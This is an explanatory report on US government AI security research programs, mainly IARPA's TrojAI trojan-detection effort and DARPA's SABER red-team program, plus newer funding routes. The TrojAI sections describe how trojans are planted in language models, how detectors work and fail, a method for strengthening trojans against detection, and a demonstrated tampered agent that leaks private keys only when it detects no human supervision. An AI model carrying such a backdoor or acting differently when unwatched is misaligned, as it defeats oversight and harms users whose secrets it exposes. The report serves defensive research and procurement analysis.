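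TrojAI couldn't include large language models until February 2023, when Meta released LLaMA, one of the first whose weights researchers could obtain. The first round on these models followed in April 2024. The test team had trained most of its earlier models from scratch, but it couldn't afford to do this with large language models, so it planted trojans in published ones by training them a little further. The April 2024 round had only 12 hidden models, compared with 504 in the first text round.

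Altogether the team built 19,264 models for the rounds, about half with trojans. It had another 28,235 left over because they were extras, were not accurate enough, or had trojans that did not work reliably. The Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* lists a public collection of these leftover models, with a warning that some may be unfit for their stated purpose.

### Why ROC-AUC joined the log score

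The log score, which rewards honest probabilities, was a problem for the early detectors. Reese and colleagues report that these detectors were often right about which models had trojans but gave poor probabilities. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting the probabilities, and learned to avoid answers near 0% or 100% because the log score heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The program eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure and kept the log score alongside it.

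ROC-AUC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen tampered model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The curve shows how many tampered models a detector catches, and how many clean ones it wrongly flags, as the user lowers the score needed for a warning.

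Suppose a detector gives three tampered models scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a tampered model with a clean one. The tampered model scores higher in eight of them, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or 0.89.

ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A detector that gives every clean model 0.90 and every tampered one 0.91 has a perfect ROC-AUC, but someone with a single suspect model would learn nothing from a score of 0.90 without knowing the cutoff between clean and tampered. The change from the log score to ROC-AUC made methods easier to compare, but lost some of what made the log score useful to a buyer.

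### Weight analysis

Most of the successful detectors used one of two methods. One of these, weight analysis, looks for traces of a trojan in a model's weights without running the model.

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021), which used TrojAI's models, gives a simple example. The last layer of an image classifier scores each class by multiplying the features found in the picture by that class's weights and adding the results. If a sticker has to make the classifier label every kind of sign as a speed limit sign, the speed limit class must score highest whatever other features are present. In most common designs the features can't be negative, so training pushes up that class's weights, and their sum stands out from the sums for other classes.

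A standard test for a single outlier, Dixon's Q-test, can then pick out the class:

Q = (largest sum − second largest) / (largest sum − smallest)

If the sums for five classes are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 22, Q is 9/12, or 0.75. If the largest were 14 instead of 22, Q would be 0.25. The natural variation differs between types of model, so the user needs examples of clean and tampered models to decide how large a Q is suspicious.

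This trace depends on a trigger that affects every class. ICSI's more general method collected statistics from all the layers and trained a classifier to tell clean models from tampered ones. It took only about ten minutes for a whole round of models that detect malicious PDF files.

The neurons in a layer can be in any order without affecting what the model does, so the same weight may be in different places in two similar models. Sorting the weights by size solves this but discards their positions. Sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one group of models trained from scratch, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 on a group that had started from published models, where the positions still matched.

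Weight analysis becomes less effective as models grow. A large model with a simple task has more weights than it needs, so a trojan can consist of tiny changes spread across them. The detector also needs many example models to learn from, and these are expensive to make when the models are large. Even when the detector works, it produces only a probability, with no trigger that an analyst could examine.

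### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to the trigger. The software takes ordinary pictures, say of stop signs, and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's score for another class, such as speed limit signs. It changes the pixels slightly in the direction that most raises that score and repeats this many times, while trying to keep the altered area small. It usually takes a large change to make a clean model classify every stop sign as a speed limit sign. If a small patch is enough, the model probably has a trojan.

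Searching every class this way is slow. Purdue's K-Arm software repeatedly shifted the search to the classes where the patch was small or shrinking fastest, which cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two well-known methods. The problem was worse in object detection, where existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model and TrojAI allowed ten minutes. Another Purdue tool, ODSCAN, reduced the time to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising objects and classes.

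Text needed a different approach from images because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. PICCOLO, also from Purdue, represents an unknown word as a set of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. It adjusts these gradually until a few words stand out, then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of them. It achieved a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 in tests on 3,839 models.

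For language models, Purdue's BAIT looks for the attacker's planned output instead of the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to produce a fixed sentence, each word of it strongly predicts the next, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each item in the model's vocabulary as a possible first word and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns suspiciously high probability.

Trigger inversion takes much more computing than weight analysis. It also generally assumes that the trigger is small and always looks the same, which isn't true of a colour filter over the whole picture. Peraton's university partners also developed GRASP, a way of strengthening a trojan so that trigger inversion misses it.

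### How well detection worked

The table gives the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each method in six rounds.

| Round | Task | Hidden models used for scoring | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 100 | 0.91 | Not listed |
| March 2021 | Positive or negative text | 504 | 0.95 | Not listed |
| December 2022 | Malicious PDF files | 120 | Not listed | 0.99 |
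| February 2023 | Object detection | 185 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| February 2024 | Malicious network traffic | 48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| April 2024 | Language models | 12 | 1.00 | Not listed |

Weight analysis did very well on the small PDF models, while trigger inversion was clearly better for object detection. Neither worked well on network traffic.

The perfect score for language models is limited evidence of how well detectors work. Twelve models are too few to show how often a detector would fail, although BAIT also averaged 0.98 on a wider set of 125. The trojans were easy to find because each produced a fixed text. One trigger, "mercury laboratory thermometer", appeared so often in the model's training data that the model would supply the last two words when given the first.

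The Software Engineering Institute then took the four detectors that had perfect scores and tested them on models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Some did much worse, and the worst result was close to guessing. In a similar experiment with smaller question-answering models, scores typically fell by less than 0.05. An attacker who can try a trigger many times, or whose model has many users, may not need it to work every time, so the weaker trojans are a realistic threat.

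The test team later made subtler trojans for language models. In one, the model answers the question correctly and then drifts into an advertisement for an invented product, worded differently each time. BAIT searches for a fixed sentence, so it seems poorly suited to detecting this trojan. Reese and colleagues conclude that the range of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's large language models. This conclusion is stronger than the April 2024 score would suggest, but it fits the later experiments better.

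### Removing trojans

A company that has spent heavily on a model won't want to discard it because of a warning, especially if the warning might be false. In the second phase, researchers therefore looked for ways to make tampered models usable. Some methods reject or clean suspicious inputs, and others change the model. For example, SEAM, from the Peraton team, retrains a model on randomly labelled examples until it loses both the trojan and the ability to do its task, then restores that ability by training it on a small set of correctly labelled examples.

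The program judged these methods by a score called fidelity:

fidelity = share of the attack's success removed × share of normal accuracy kept

If a method cuts a trigger's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A clean model has no attack to remove, so the first factor is 1.

SRI's best method for images scored 0.94 in one part of the program's final report and 0.97 in another, compared with 0.52 for deleting some of the model's weights. SRI's method corrects the model's internal signals while the model is running, so the trojan stays in the weights. SRI trained the method on 288 sign classifiers, half of them with trojans. Someone facing an unfamiliar kind of attack would not have such a good set of examples.

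Results for language models were poor. At the end of December 2024, the best entry on the leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52. The leaderboard averages imply that 9 of the 21 models were clean, so a method that did nothing would have scored about 0.43. After the best entry's repairs, triggers still worked 66% of the time. Another entry reduced this to about 40%, but its models then scored 25% on a four-option multiple-choice exam, the score expected from guessing.

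Reese and colleagues call complete trojan removal an unsolved scientific problem. Existing methods can reduce the threat, but the defender can't be sure that nothing remains. Precautionary treatment can also make a clean model worse for no benefit.

### Which of the announcement's choices lasted

TrojAI kept its focus on finished models, its hidden tests, and its ban on human help during those tests. Many of its other choices changed, some because of how the detectors performed and others because AI had changed.

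The performers' results led to the new scoring measure. They also led the test team to replace the fixed-text trojans in language models, which had proved too easy to find. Detectors also tended to overfit, meaning they learned the peculiarities of their examples instead of general signs of a trojan. When NIST ran detectors from three image rounds on one another's models, most did much worse outside their own round. One from ARM and the University of California, San Diego did well on the round it was built for and poorly on the other two. Purdue's detectors became more general with each round but remained uneven. The test team gradually published fewer example models to push all performers toward more general detectors.

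False alarms from accidental weaknesses in clean models were harder to fix and remained a problem throughout the program. Purdue's Ex-Ray helped by comparing a suspected trigger with the real differences between two classes. For example, if two people differ only in their noses, a patch that changes the nose and makes the model mistake one person for the other isn't evidence of an attack. Adding Ex-Ray to one existing scanner improved its accuracy by 17% to 41%, depending on the test.

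About half of all the models built for the rounds had trojans, so the test team also seems to have dropped the planned stages in which only 2% did. That leaves a large gap in the testing, because false alarms matter most when tampered models are rare. The program did try its methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems.

Other changes came from new kinds of model. LLaMA's release made the language-model rounds possible, but because such models were so large, the test team had to modify published ones and accept much smaller tests. The work on removal is harder to explain in either way. Reese and colleagues attribute it to interest from academics, industry and government, and to theoretical work from 2022 suggesting that removal might be practical even where perfect detection was not.

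The program only partly kept to the idea that performers would work as one team. The public leaderboard ranked them against one another, and the final report often calls the rounds a competition. But when the test team combined detectors, combinations from different performers did better than those from a single performer, which supports the original reasoning.

Anyone could enter the rounds, but Reese and colleagues say they had hoped for more involvement from outside researchers. SIGNAL Media, by contrast, reported that the program manager thought TrojAI was affecting related science before the program had finished. Both could be true if outsiders mostly downloaded the data and rarely submitted detectors. Submitting a detector meant packaging research code to run unattended on a government computer, which is a lot of work for a team without IARPA funding.

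### What TrojAI left undone

Reese and colleagues list models with more than about seven billion weights among the program's gaps, although the largest they tested had up to nine billion. Leading commercial models are far larger. The program also didn't cover agents or reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and it ended just as both were becoming important. The final report says other IARPA and DARPA programs are looking to continue the work.

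Trojans may be especially difficult to detect in agents. In one published demonstration, a tampered agent checks for signs that a person is supervising it and leaks private keys only if it finds none. Trigger inversion has no sticker or phrase to reconstruct in this case, and weight analysis already works poorly on models of the size agents use.

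## SABER: questions and answers while an announcement is open

DARPA published no draft announcement for SABER, its program on attacks against AI in military vehicles. Companies could ask questions once the final text was out, and DARPA posted 99 questions with its answers. This makes SABER easier to follow than TrojAI, where the comments stayed private. But DARPA had settled the program's aims before it answered them.

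### What DARPA wanted

DARPA wants a standing "red team", a group with permission to act as the enemy and find weaknesses before a real enemy does. The Pentagon has established procedures for testing ordinary computer security in the field but, according to DARPA's announcement of March 12, 2025, nothing comparable for AI. According to DARPA's Proposers' Day slides, the Pentagon also has no testing ground for an AI red team and no proper guidelines for certifying one.

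An attack that works in a laboratory may be less effective on a battlefield, where the attacker has to gain access first and the light, weather and viewing angle keep changing. DARPA therefore treats the laboratory results as an upper limit and wants to know how effective the attacks remain in the field. It also wants the red team to examine everything around the model, including the sensors, the stored data and the retraining process.

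The announcement covers four kinds of technique: physical changes to the surroundings, attacks on the model, cyberattacks, and electronic warfare, which uses radio and other emissions to disrupt sensors. A team can use any of these, but the effect has to come through the vehicle's AI, so taking over the steering directly doesn't count.

SABER covers AI that interprets data, such as a model that recognises obstacles, and excludes generative AI, such as chatbots. Nathaniel Bastian, the program manager, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that companies are already testing generative models for weaknesses but aren't focused on older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems. If he is right, SABER funds work that companies would probably not do on their own.

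### Three groups and two exercises

Only one of SABER's three groups, the research performers who develop the techniques, was open to applicants. DARPA expected to fund several teams to work on individual techniques and a single team to combine them into a toolkit. A second group, drawn from existing DARPA and government projects, provides the vehicles. The third is a government team, which may include national laboratories and university-affiliated research centres. It plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures the damage.

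The government team therefore grades its own attacks. In GARD and TrojAI, the testers were separate from the researchers. DARPA may assign attacking and grading to different organisations on the team, but the announcement doesn't require this.

The program has one 24-month phase. After four months of preparation, the red team spends nine months on self-driving ground vehicles and nine on helicopter-style drones, then two months wrapping up. Each nine-month exercise includes four week-long experiments, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. The first experiment uses only existing tools, to set a baseline. The red team tries to reduce the ground vehicles' average speed on the way to a destination and to make the drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance.

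### How DARPA scores the red team

DARPA calls its measure AI Red Team Effectiveness, or ARTE:

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The θs are weights that add up to 1 and reflect how much each part matters. DARPA wants the score to be 10% above the baseline in the third month of each exercise, 20% in the sixth and 40% in the ninth.

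Suppose the three weights are equal. In the baseline experiment, an attack slows a vehicle to 80% of its normal speed, with a time of 0.7 and a cost of 0.6. The average of the three is 0.7, so the score is 1.43. A score 40% higher would be 2.0, which requires an average of 0.5. The red team could reach that score by slowing the vehicle to 20% of its normal speed for the same time and cost, or by leaving the speed at 80% and reducing the time to 0.4 and the cost to 0.3.

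So the red team can meet the final target without doing more damage than it did at the start. This makes some sense, because an enemy is more likely to use an attack that is quick and cheap. But a military buyer would need to see the three parts separately to know how vulnerable a vehicle is.

The slides contain a mistake in the measure for drones. They divide the failure rate under attack by the normal success rate, so a more damaging attack would raise P and lower the score. The announcement avoids this by using the same measure of performance with and without an attack. None of the published questions mentions the problem.

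### From the first notice to the announcement

Companies had one formal chance to contribute before the announcement. On January 17, 2025, DARPA's *Request for Information* (2025) asked industry and universities about tools for finding weaknesses in military AI. Replies were due on February 28, and DARPA planned to use them to identify gaps for "a future program".

DARPA had already chosen much of SABER's design. Its *Future Program* (2025), a special notice of January 29, describes the red team, the ground and air vehicles, the four kinds of technique, and the need for one team to integrate them. All of this is in the March announcement. The replies to the request for information could have influenced the details, but they were due only twelve days before DARPA published the announcement.

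The Proposers' Day was on March 12. According to the agenda, people could submit questions during a break at 10:15. Bastian would read them while the audience looked for partners, then start answering at 11:30. HigherGov, a site that tracks federal contracts, lists the announcement as released at 11:31. The audience's questions therefore came too late to affect the announcement.

DARPA also held an afternoon session open only to US citizens and permanent residents from US organisations, so the public record of what it told proposers that day may be incomplete.

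There is strong evidence that DARPA published no draft. Intelligence Community News' *SABER* page lists notices from January 29, February 7 and March 12, none of which is a draft. GovSignals lists the solicitation's files as the announcement, two amendments, templates and model contracts.

### What people asked

DARPA took questions until March 31, the day abstracts were due. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), which carries that date, numbers its questions from 1 to 100 but skips 21. The table sorts the 99 questions by main subject. The counts are approximate because some questions could fit under two headings.

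| Main subject | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 23 | Does the program include defence? |
| Roles, exercises and scoring | 21 | How long will each experiment last? |
| Test systems and equipment | 18 | What will performers learn about the vehicles? |
| Proposals, awards and contract terms | 14 | How much money should a team ask for? |
| Security clearance and citizenship | 13 | Can a permanent resident lead the research? |
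| Team make-up | 10 | Can a subcontractor join several bids? |

Many of the questions on scope were about how to tell an ordinary cyberattack from an attack on AI. The announcement and the slides had both covered this, so the distinction was evidently hard to apply. DARPA repeatedly answered that the effect had to be on the AI.

Some of DARPA's answers were not much help. It answered several questions by referring people back to the announcement, and it replied only "No" when asked to expand on how the drones would resist electronic warfare.

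### Answers that affected what a team could offer

The clearest change concerned subcontractors. The announcement allowed a potential subcontractor to team with only one lead company, but DARPA said in its answers that a subcontractor could join several bids, as long as it ended up working for only one winner. A small firm with an unusual skill therefore no longer has to guess which large company will win.

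In answer to one question, DARPA said the lead company needed classified storage before the award. The announcement required the lead company to be able to store secret material, but it also asked for a plan to have enough approved sites within 90 days of the award. A company could have read this as permission to arrange its storage after winning. Another questioner pointed out that approval for a new secure facility can take more than six months, so a start-up without one might have done better to join another company's team.

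It is unclear how far a company could rely on either answer. Under the announcement's terms, its text takes precedence over the attachments and websites that are part of the solicitation. A subcontractor that joined three bids therefore took a small risk, unless DARPA also changed the rule in an amendment.

Other answers helped teams decide what to propose:

- A team could offer one specialised technique. DARPA gave no extra credit for covering everything, since it planned to assemble the red team from several winners.
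- Every proposal had to address both ground vehicles and drones, though a team could offer a different solution for each. A company that worked only on drones would have had to widen its proposal or find a partner.
- Defence was out of scope. Performers would share what they learned with the vehicles' developers, but DARPA wouldn't pay them to make the vehicles more robust.
- The exercises would test several levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to very little. The announcement had stressed that the red team would get no passwords or model weights in advance, so this answer gave more hope to teams whose methods need inside information.

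DARPA also told universities that it would have to approve any publication and that the lead researcher should be a US citizen with a clearance. A professor who needed to publish quickly, or whose students came mostly from abroad, could tell from this that SABER was a poor fit.

### The two amendments

DARPA extended the deadline for full proposals twice. On April 7 it moved the date from May 6 to May 20, according to GovernmentContracts, and on April 23 it extended the deadline again. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Deadline extended on project to determine vulnerability of military AI systems* (2025) gives the final date as June 3. The extensions gave teams about twelve weeks to write a proposal instead of eight, and gave those that had submitted abstracts more time to act on DARPA's feedback.

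The first amendment came with a new version of the template for the technical and management part of the proposal. The extra time may have been meant for classified proposals. A computer-generated summary of one version of the announcement on Sweetspot, another contract-tracking site, mentions longer timelines for them, though such summaries aren't very reliable. The original text also needed clarifying, because it gave both March 31 and April 10 as deadlines for much the same notice about classified material.

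There is no public sign that either amendment changed the technical content. DARPA's *SABER* page still described the same red team and kinds of vehicle in January 2026, and the awards fit the original two-year plan, so a major redesign is very unlikely. A small edit to the scope or scoring is harder to rule out because the contract listings show the new dates but not the amendments' full wording.

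### Awards and results so far

Bastian told SIGNAL Media that he was "blown away by the amount of interest" in the abstracts. DARPA had told proposers to plan to start in early November 2025, but the first known awards are dated February 1, 2026, about three months later.

According to SAM Daily's copy of the award notice, DARPA will reimburse BAE Systems' costs under a $3,888,370 award because the research is too uncertain for a fixed price. The notice doesn't specify which part of the program BAE will work on.

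Kitware, a software research company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract on May 4 (Kitware, 2026). It is developing physical techniques with Scientific Systems Company, which specialises in autonomous vehicles. The contract is probably separate from the other award of February 1, for $4,699,075, because a company would be unlikely to round $4.7 million down to $4 million. If so, the three awards total about $12.6 million. It isn't clear who is building the toolkit.

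DARPA has published no results. If the 24 months began in February 2026, the first exercise started in June, and the red team should have finished three of its four experiments with ground vehicles by the end of November. The drones would follow in March 2027. Much of the work is secret, and performers need permission to publish the rest, so the scores may never become public.

### What public answers can and cannot influence

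When an agency publishes its answers, anyone can compare them with the companies' questions and the announcement's earlier wording. For example, outsiders can see that DARPA loosened the subcontractor rule in reply to a question, whereas nobody outside IARPA can trace any change in TrojAI's announcement to a comment. DARPA's staff may have intended the looser rule all along, though, and worded the announcement badly.

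Public answers also reach every proposer at the same time, but the questions are published with them and can reveal the asker's plans. DARPA left out the names, but every rival could read one questioner's description of using different methods against a ground vehicle's laser sensor and a drone's camera. A company commenting privately on a draft can give more detail without revealing its plans to rivals.

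None of the 99 answers promised to change a goal, a target or the length of the program. By March, DARPA had planned exercises near Seattle and at West Point and had identified military organisations that might take over the results. The vehicles were coming from existing projects. Adding defence to SABER, for example, would have required a new scoring method and probably more money, and teams already writing proposals would have had to start again. DARPA could have made such changes by amending the announcement, but one company's question was unlikely to persuade it to do so.

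DARPA left some choices open. It planned to set the scaling of time and cost after each baseline experiment, and to use the exercises to explore how well attacks could avoid detection. The companies it funded may be able to influence those choices, as TrojAI's performers did. A company that wanted SABER to cover defence or language models would have had to make its case before the special notice of January 29, only twelve days after the request for information came out.

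## Funding routes that do without a broad agency announcement

SABER's first known awards came almost eleven months after its announcement. In 2026 IARPA and DARPA also tried routes they hoped would be quicker. IARPA set up an Emerging Technology Accelerator and a Solutions Marketplace, and DARPA and NSF started AI Forge. The Accelerator's programs aren't about AI security, but they show how IARPA now starts new research.

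### Other transactions in practice

Both IARPA routes use other transactions, which are agreements whose terms an agency and a company largely negotiate themselves. Defence law covers research agreements in one section and prototype agreements in another. If an agency chose a team competitively and the team's prototype succeeds, the law also lets the agency buy the finished product from that team without another competition. Intelligence law extends these powers to IARPA's parent office.

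A prototype can be software, and it doesn't have to be nearly finished. DARPA tells applicants that it may use a prototype agreement even when the work needs significant research, as long as the main aim is to produce something the government might acquire.

Congress attached conditions to prototype agreements so that they would bring in newcomers. Smith (2026), in *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*, lists three, of which a prototype project must meet at least one:

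- A non-traditional defence contractor or a non-profit research institution plays a significant part.
- All the significant participants from outside the government are small businesses or non-traditional contractors.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.

A non-traditional contractor is, roughly, one that hasn't recently held a defence contract under the full federal cost accounting standards. If a project to build a detector for poisoned training data costs $3 million, a start-up could do it entirely with government money. A large defence contractor would have to get $1 million from other sources, or give a start-up or a non-profit laboratory a significant share of the work.

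The freedom to negotiate matters most for data rights. Under a standard defence contract, the government usually gets very broad rights in software that it paid a company to write. Under an other transaction, a company that already sells a detector could agree to adapt it for an agency, grant a licence to use the result, and keep all other rights. But the agency can also bargain, and a start-up without a good lawyer may get worse terms than the standard clauses offer.

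### The Emerging Technology Accelerator

IARPA presented the Accelerator's first five programs at a Proposers' Day in Rockville, Maryland, on January 7, 2026. The notice for the event, IARPA's *ETA Proposers Day (ARCADE, COSMIC, DECIPHER, LOCUS, MOVES)* (2025), describes a "new type of program", lean and limited to capabilities that intelligence agencies can use directly. More than 550 people registered, according to IARPA (2026). All five programs apply AI to intelligence tasks:

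- ARCADE is an assistant for engineers who design electrical circuits.
- COSMIC combines commercial satellite data with public information about locations to answer analysts' questions.
- DECIPHER works out what new slang and coded language mean.
- LocUS uses sounds and images to work out where somebody filmed a video.
- MOVES uses video to assess neurological conditions from a distance.

None of them is an AI security program. An enemy might well try to deceive COSMIC, but studying such attacks isn't its stated aim.

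IARPA released the programs on April 29. As with TrojAI, another agency handles the purchasing. Govly, a contract-tracking site, lists it as the Interior Department's Interior Business Center. A team first submits a white paper and, if invited to continue, writes a full technical proposal and possibly a cost proposal. According to Sweetspot's *A--DOI-ETA-FY26-30*, the deadline was June 30 and the plan is to award several prototype agreements over fiscal years 2026 to 2030. IARPA has kept two of TrojAI's most useful features, software delivered in containers and independent testing.

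Companies had their best chance to influence the programs in the sixteen weeks between the Proposers' Day and the release. TrojAI's period was only nine weeks, but even with the longer one, the five programs stayed the same. Comments may have changed a target or a test, though there is no public evidence of this. IARPA doesn't seem to have announced any awards yet.

### The Solutions Marketplace

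The IARPA Solutions Marketplace is a catalogue of technologies that IARPA has assessed and that other agencies can buy or fund. IARPA's partner, the Applied Research Institute, manages it. The solicitation was posted on July 17, according to Starbridge's *IARPA Solutions Marketplace RFP* (2026), and accepts submissions from August 1, 2026 to July 31, 2027.

"Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Security" is one of five focus areas in the official announcement by IARPA (2026). Its topics include:

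- detecting poisoned training data
- defending models against deceptive inputs while they are running
- protecting a model's weights from theft, and from rivals who copy its abilities by training on its answers
- keeping a tamper-proof record of how a model was trained
- guarding computing clusters against physical attack
- testing AI security products, including through red teaming

The area also covers phishing detection and software that writes and checks patches for the many flaws that advanced models are now finding. Both use AI for cyber defence, so an award in this area won't necessarily be for AI security. The announcement doesn't name trojans, but a detector for them would probably fit under data poisoning or model integrity.

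An applicant's main submission is a video of up to five minutes, accompanied by a form and five slides. The video must define the problem, explain the technical approach, describe the benefit to intelligence work and set out how the applicant would charge. Everything submitted must be unclassified and free of proprietary information. American companies, universities, non-profits and individuals can apply, as can foreign ones if export laws allow it.

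Staff first check the submission's format, usually within two business days. At least three experts then assess it, including one each from government, industry and academia. Technical merit counts for 45%, mission impact for 30%, the definition of the problem for 15% and the pricing model for 10%. The pricing score depends on how clearly the company explains its pricing, and the price itself doesn't count at this stage. A government official then decides whether the submission is "awardable". IARPA has published no passing score, so a company can't work out in advance whether strong science would make up for a vague account of how the work would help analysts.

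The industry expert could work for a competitor. IARPA bars assessors from judging their own products or any company in which they have a financial interest, but not from judging competitors. It also makes them sign non-disclosure agreements and watches for inconsistent ratings. The ban on proprietary information limits how much a competitor could learn, but a hostile rating could still hurt the company being assessed.

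IARPA collects submissions each month and aims to send results within 30 days of the month's end. A small company that submits a detector for poisoned data on September 10 should therefore hear by October 30. If the panel turns the submission down, the company gets the ratings and comments, can discuss them at weekly office hours, and can submit again as often as it likes while the call is open. If the official accepts it, the video stays in the catalogue for 24 months.

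An intelligence agency that finds the video can then negotiate an award for research, a prototype or production without another competition. A second agency can use the same video to negotiate its own award. IARPA (2026) tells applicants that payment, schedule, price and intellectual property terms may all be negotiable. But acceptance doesn't guarantee an award, and it's possible that no agency will contact the company during the two years.

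The Marketplace relies partly on the BAA rule. IARPA's announcement cites both the legal powers behind other transactions and section 35.102, the rewritten BAA rule. Because an open call followed by expert review meets much the same conditions as a BAA, agencies can also award ordinary research contracts from the catalogue. Citing section 35.102 also suggests that IARPA has adopted the rewritten rules.

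*IARPA Solutions Marketplace for Intelligence Community (IC)*, a guide by the consultancy Everglade, tells companies that early submitters will shape future focus areas. IARPA says it expects the areas to change as its government customers and their missions change, but it doesn't mention submitters.

Each company grants the government a licence to use its video for market research and for developing requirements. A good video about poisoned data could influence what an agency asks for later, even if the company never wins an award. This resembles a reply to an RFI, except that the company is also being considered for a contract. A company whose idea fits none of the named areas can submit it under "other" relevant solutions.

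IARPA planned to let government users search the first accepted entries starting in September 2026. It doesn't seem to have published the number of entries or any awards made from them, so it's too early to say whether agencies are using the catalogue.

### AI Forge

AI companies helped choose the research problems for AI Forge, and universities compete for the money to work on them. The program covers interpretability (why a model behaves as it does), control (how to keep AI systems within the limits their operators set), and adversarial robustness (how to make AI systems withstand deliberate attack).

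Only the last is strictly AI security, but the others overlap with it. One of the control challenges, for example, is to build a verifiable record of where every part of an AI system came from. DARPA presents this mainly as a way to prevent accidental errors from spreading, though a buyer could also use the record to trace a poisoned dataset.

In January 2026 DARPA brought together eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials. DARPA reports that they reached consensus on what became 15 research challenges, which it published on June 1 and plans to revise every six months. Under a BAA, a company can usually comment only after officials have written a draft or at least chosen the subject, whereas here the companies were present while officials were choosing.

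The request for information came out on the same day as the challenges, so the replies could not have influenced the first list. In *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA addressed the request to American universities and allowed each to send one reply of up to eight pages, with a senior official's approval. DARPA asked about their expertise, computing facilities and links to defence companies, and asked them to rank the three subjects by interest, but did not ask what was wrong with the challenges.

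DARPA also asked whether a university had ever signed a government-related subcontract within 30 days of selection and, if not, which terms had delayed signing. The answers could help DARPA find universities that can start quickly, or change the terms that slow others down.

DARPA reports receiving nearly 130 replies. In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (2026), program manager Matthew Marge wrote that they would "directly inform" the call for abstracts. DARPA shares the replies with government staff and with AI companies' representatives in the program, but not with the public.

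The RFI replies also went into a list of universities interested in the work. *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that operates the program's website, states that a partner university need not be on this list, which implies that the lead university must be. The RFI was officially just for planning, but in practice it also served as registration for the competition.

**Competing for the money.** Riverside Research, a non-profit, runs the competitions:

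1. Riverside sends the universities in the program a call for abstracts.
2. Each university submits one abstract of up to five pages, on one challenge.
3. A governing council picks a subset of the teams to present their ideas at a Pitch Day.
4. The council chooses the winners, and Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each.
5. The teams work for twelve months and then demonstrate their results to the council.

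The RFI had mentioned projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, but the first cycle had a cap of $1.5 million. Computing costs are separate, because the program provides cloud computing and access to advanced models. These resources may be worth more to a university than the cash, since few academic groups can afford to experiment on the largest models.

AI Forge accepts only one abstract from each university, which makes it less open than it first appears. If a university has three good groups in AI security, two must drop out or join the third before anyone in the government sees their ideas. Only citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project, and national laboratories can't take part. A company can join as a partner with Riverside's approval, but can't lead.

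By late August, the first cycle had closed, 129 institutions had joined, and no projects were active, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. GovSignals' pages don't name the first winners.

By November the challenges had changed. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine for the second cycle, under four subjects instead of three. The new subject, AI assurance, mostly regroups earlier challenges. It covers checking scientific results from AI systems that surpass human experts, which was an interpretability challenge in June, and judging whether a system is still fit for its mission, which was close to a June control challenge. Adversarial robustness now has two challenges: keeping a mission going while attackers adapt, and restoring a compromised system. Neither DARPA nor GovSignals explains who asked for these changes.

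### How the routes compare with a BAA

| | BAA for a program | Accelerator | Marketplace | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can lead | Usually any capable team | US companies and other eligible US organisations | Almost anyone, including individuals | US universities and military academies |
| First submission | Often an abstract or concept paper | White paper | Five-minute video and slides | Five-page abstract |
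| Who decides | Agency, after expert review | Government | Government official, after a panel of at least three; each buyer then decides | Governing council |
| Timing | SABER: almost 11 months from announcement to first known awards | Two months to respond; no known awards yet | One to two months to an "awardable" rating; no promise of an award | Nearly three months from RFI to the close of the first cycle |
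| Rights in the results | Depend on the program and type of award | Negotiable | Negotiable | Permissive open-source licence expected |
| Length of work | Often three to five years | Agreements planned over fiscal years 2026 to 2030 | Up to the buyer | 12 months |

These timings are not directly comparable, because an awardable rating only makes a company eligible to negotiate, whereas SABER's eleven months ended with signed awards. A fair comparison would need the time from a company's first submission to its first payment, which no one has published for the Marketplace.

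A BAA doesn't have to be slow. The rule for BAAs sets no minimum length for the competition, and much of SABER's delay may have come from security requirements and negotiation. The newer routes are faster partly because they require less from applicants at the start. A panel can assess a five-minute video in an afternoon, but someone still has to check later that the detector works.

The best route for data rights depends on how a team plans to use its work. A start-up that hopes to sell its detector to several agencies would probably prefer the Marketplace. A university group that publishes its code anyway loses little under AI Forge, but DARPA told universities not to reply to the RFI if they couldn't accept shared intellectual property. A team that wants to patent a method and license it exclusively would do better with another route.

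### The agencies' case

IARPA argues that the older process takes too long and discourages new firms. When IARPA (2026) launched the Marketplace, its acting deputy director, Jack Cooper, said companies could now get funding without delays that intelligence agencies "simply cannot afford". IARPA also expects to save money, because agencies that can see what others have assessed are less likely to pay for the same thing again.

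The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, makes a similar argument about AI security, warning that traditional bureaucratic processes could leave federal work permanently behind the technology. BENGAL illustrates this risk because, by IARPA's account, there was a long gap between proposals and work.

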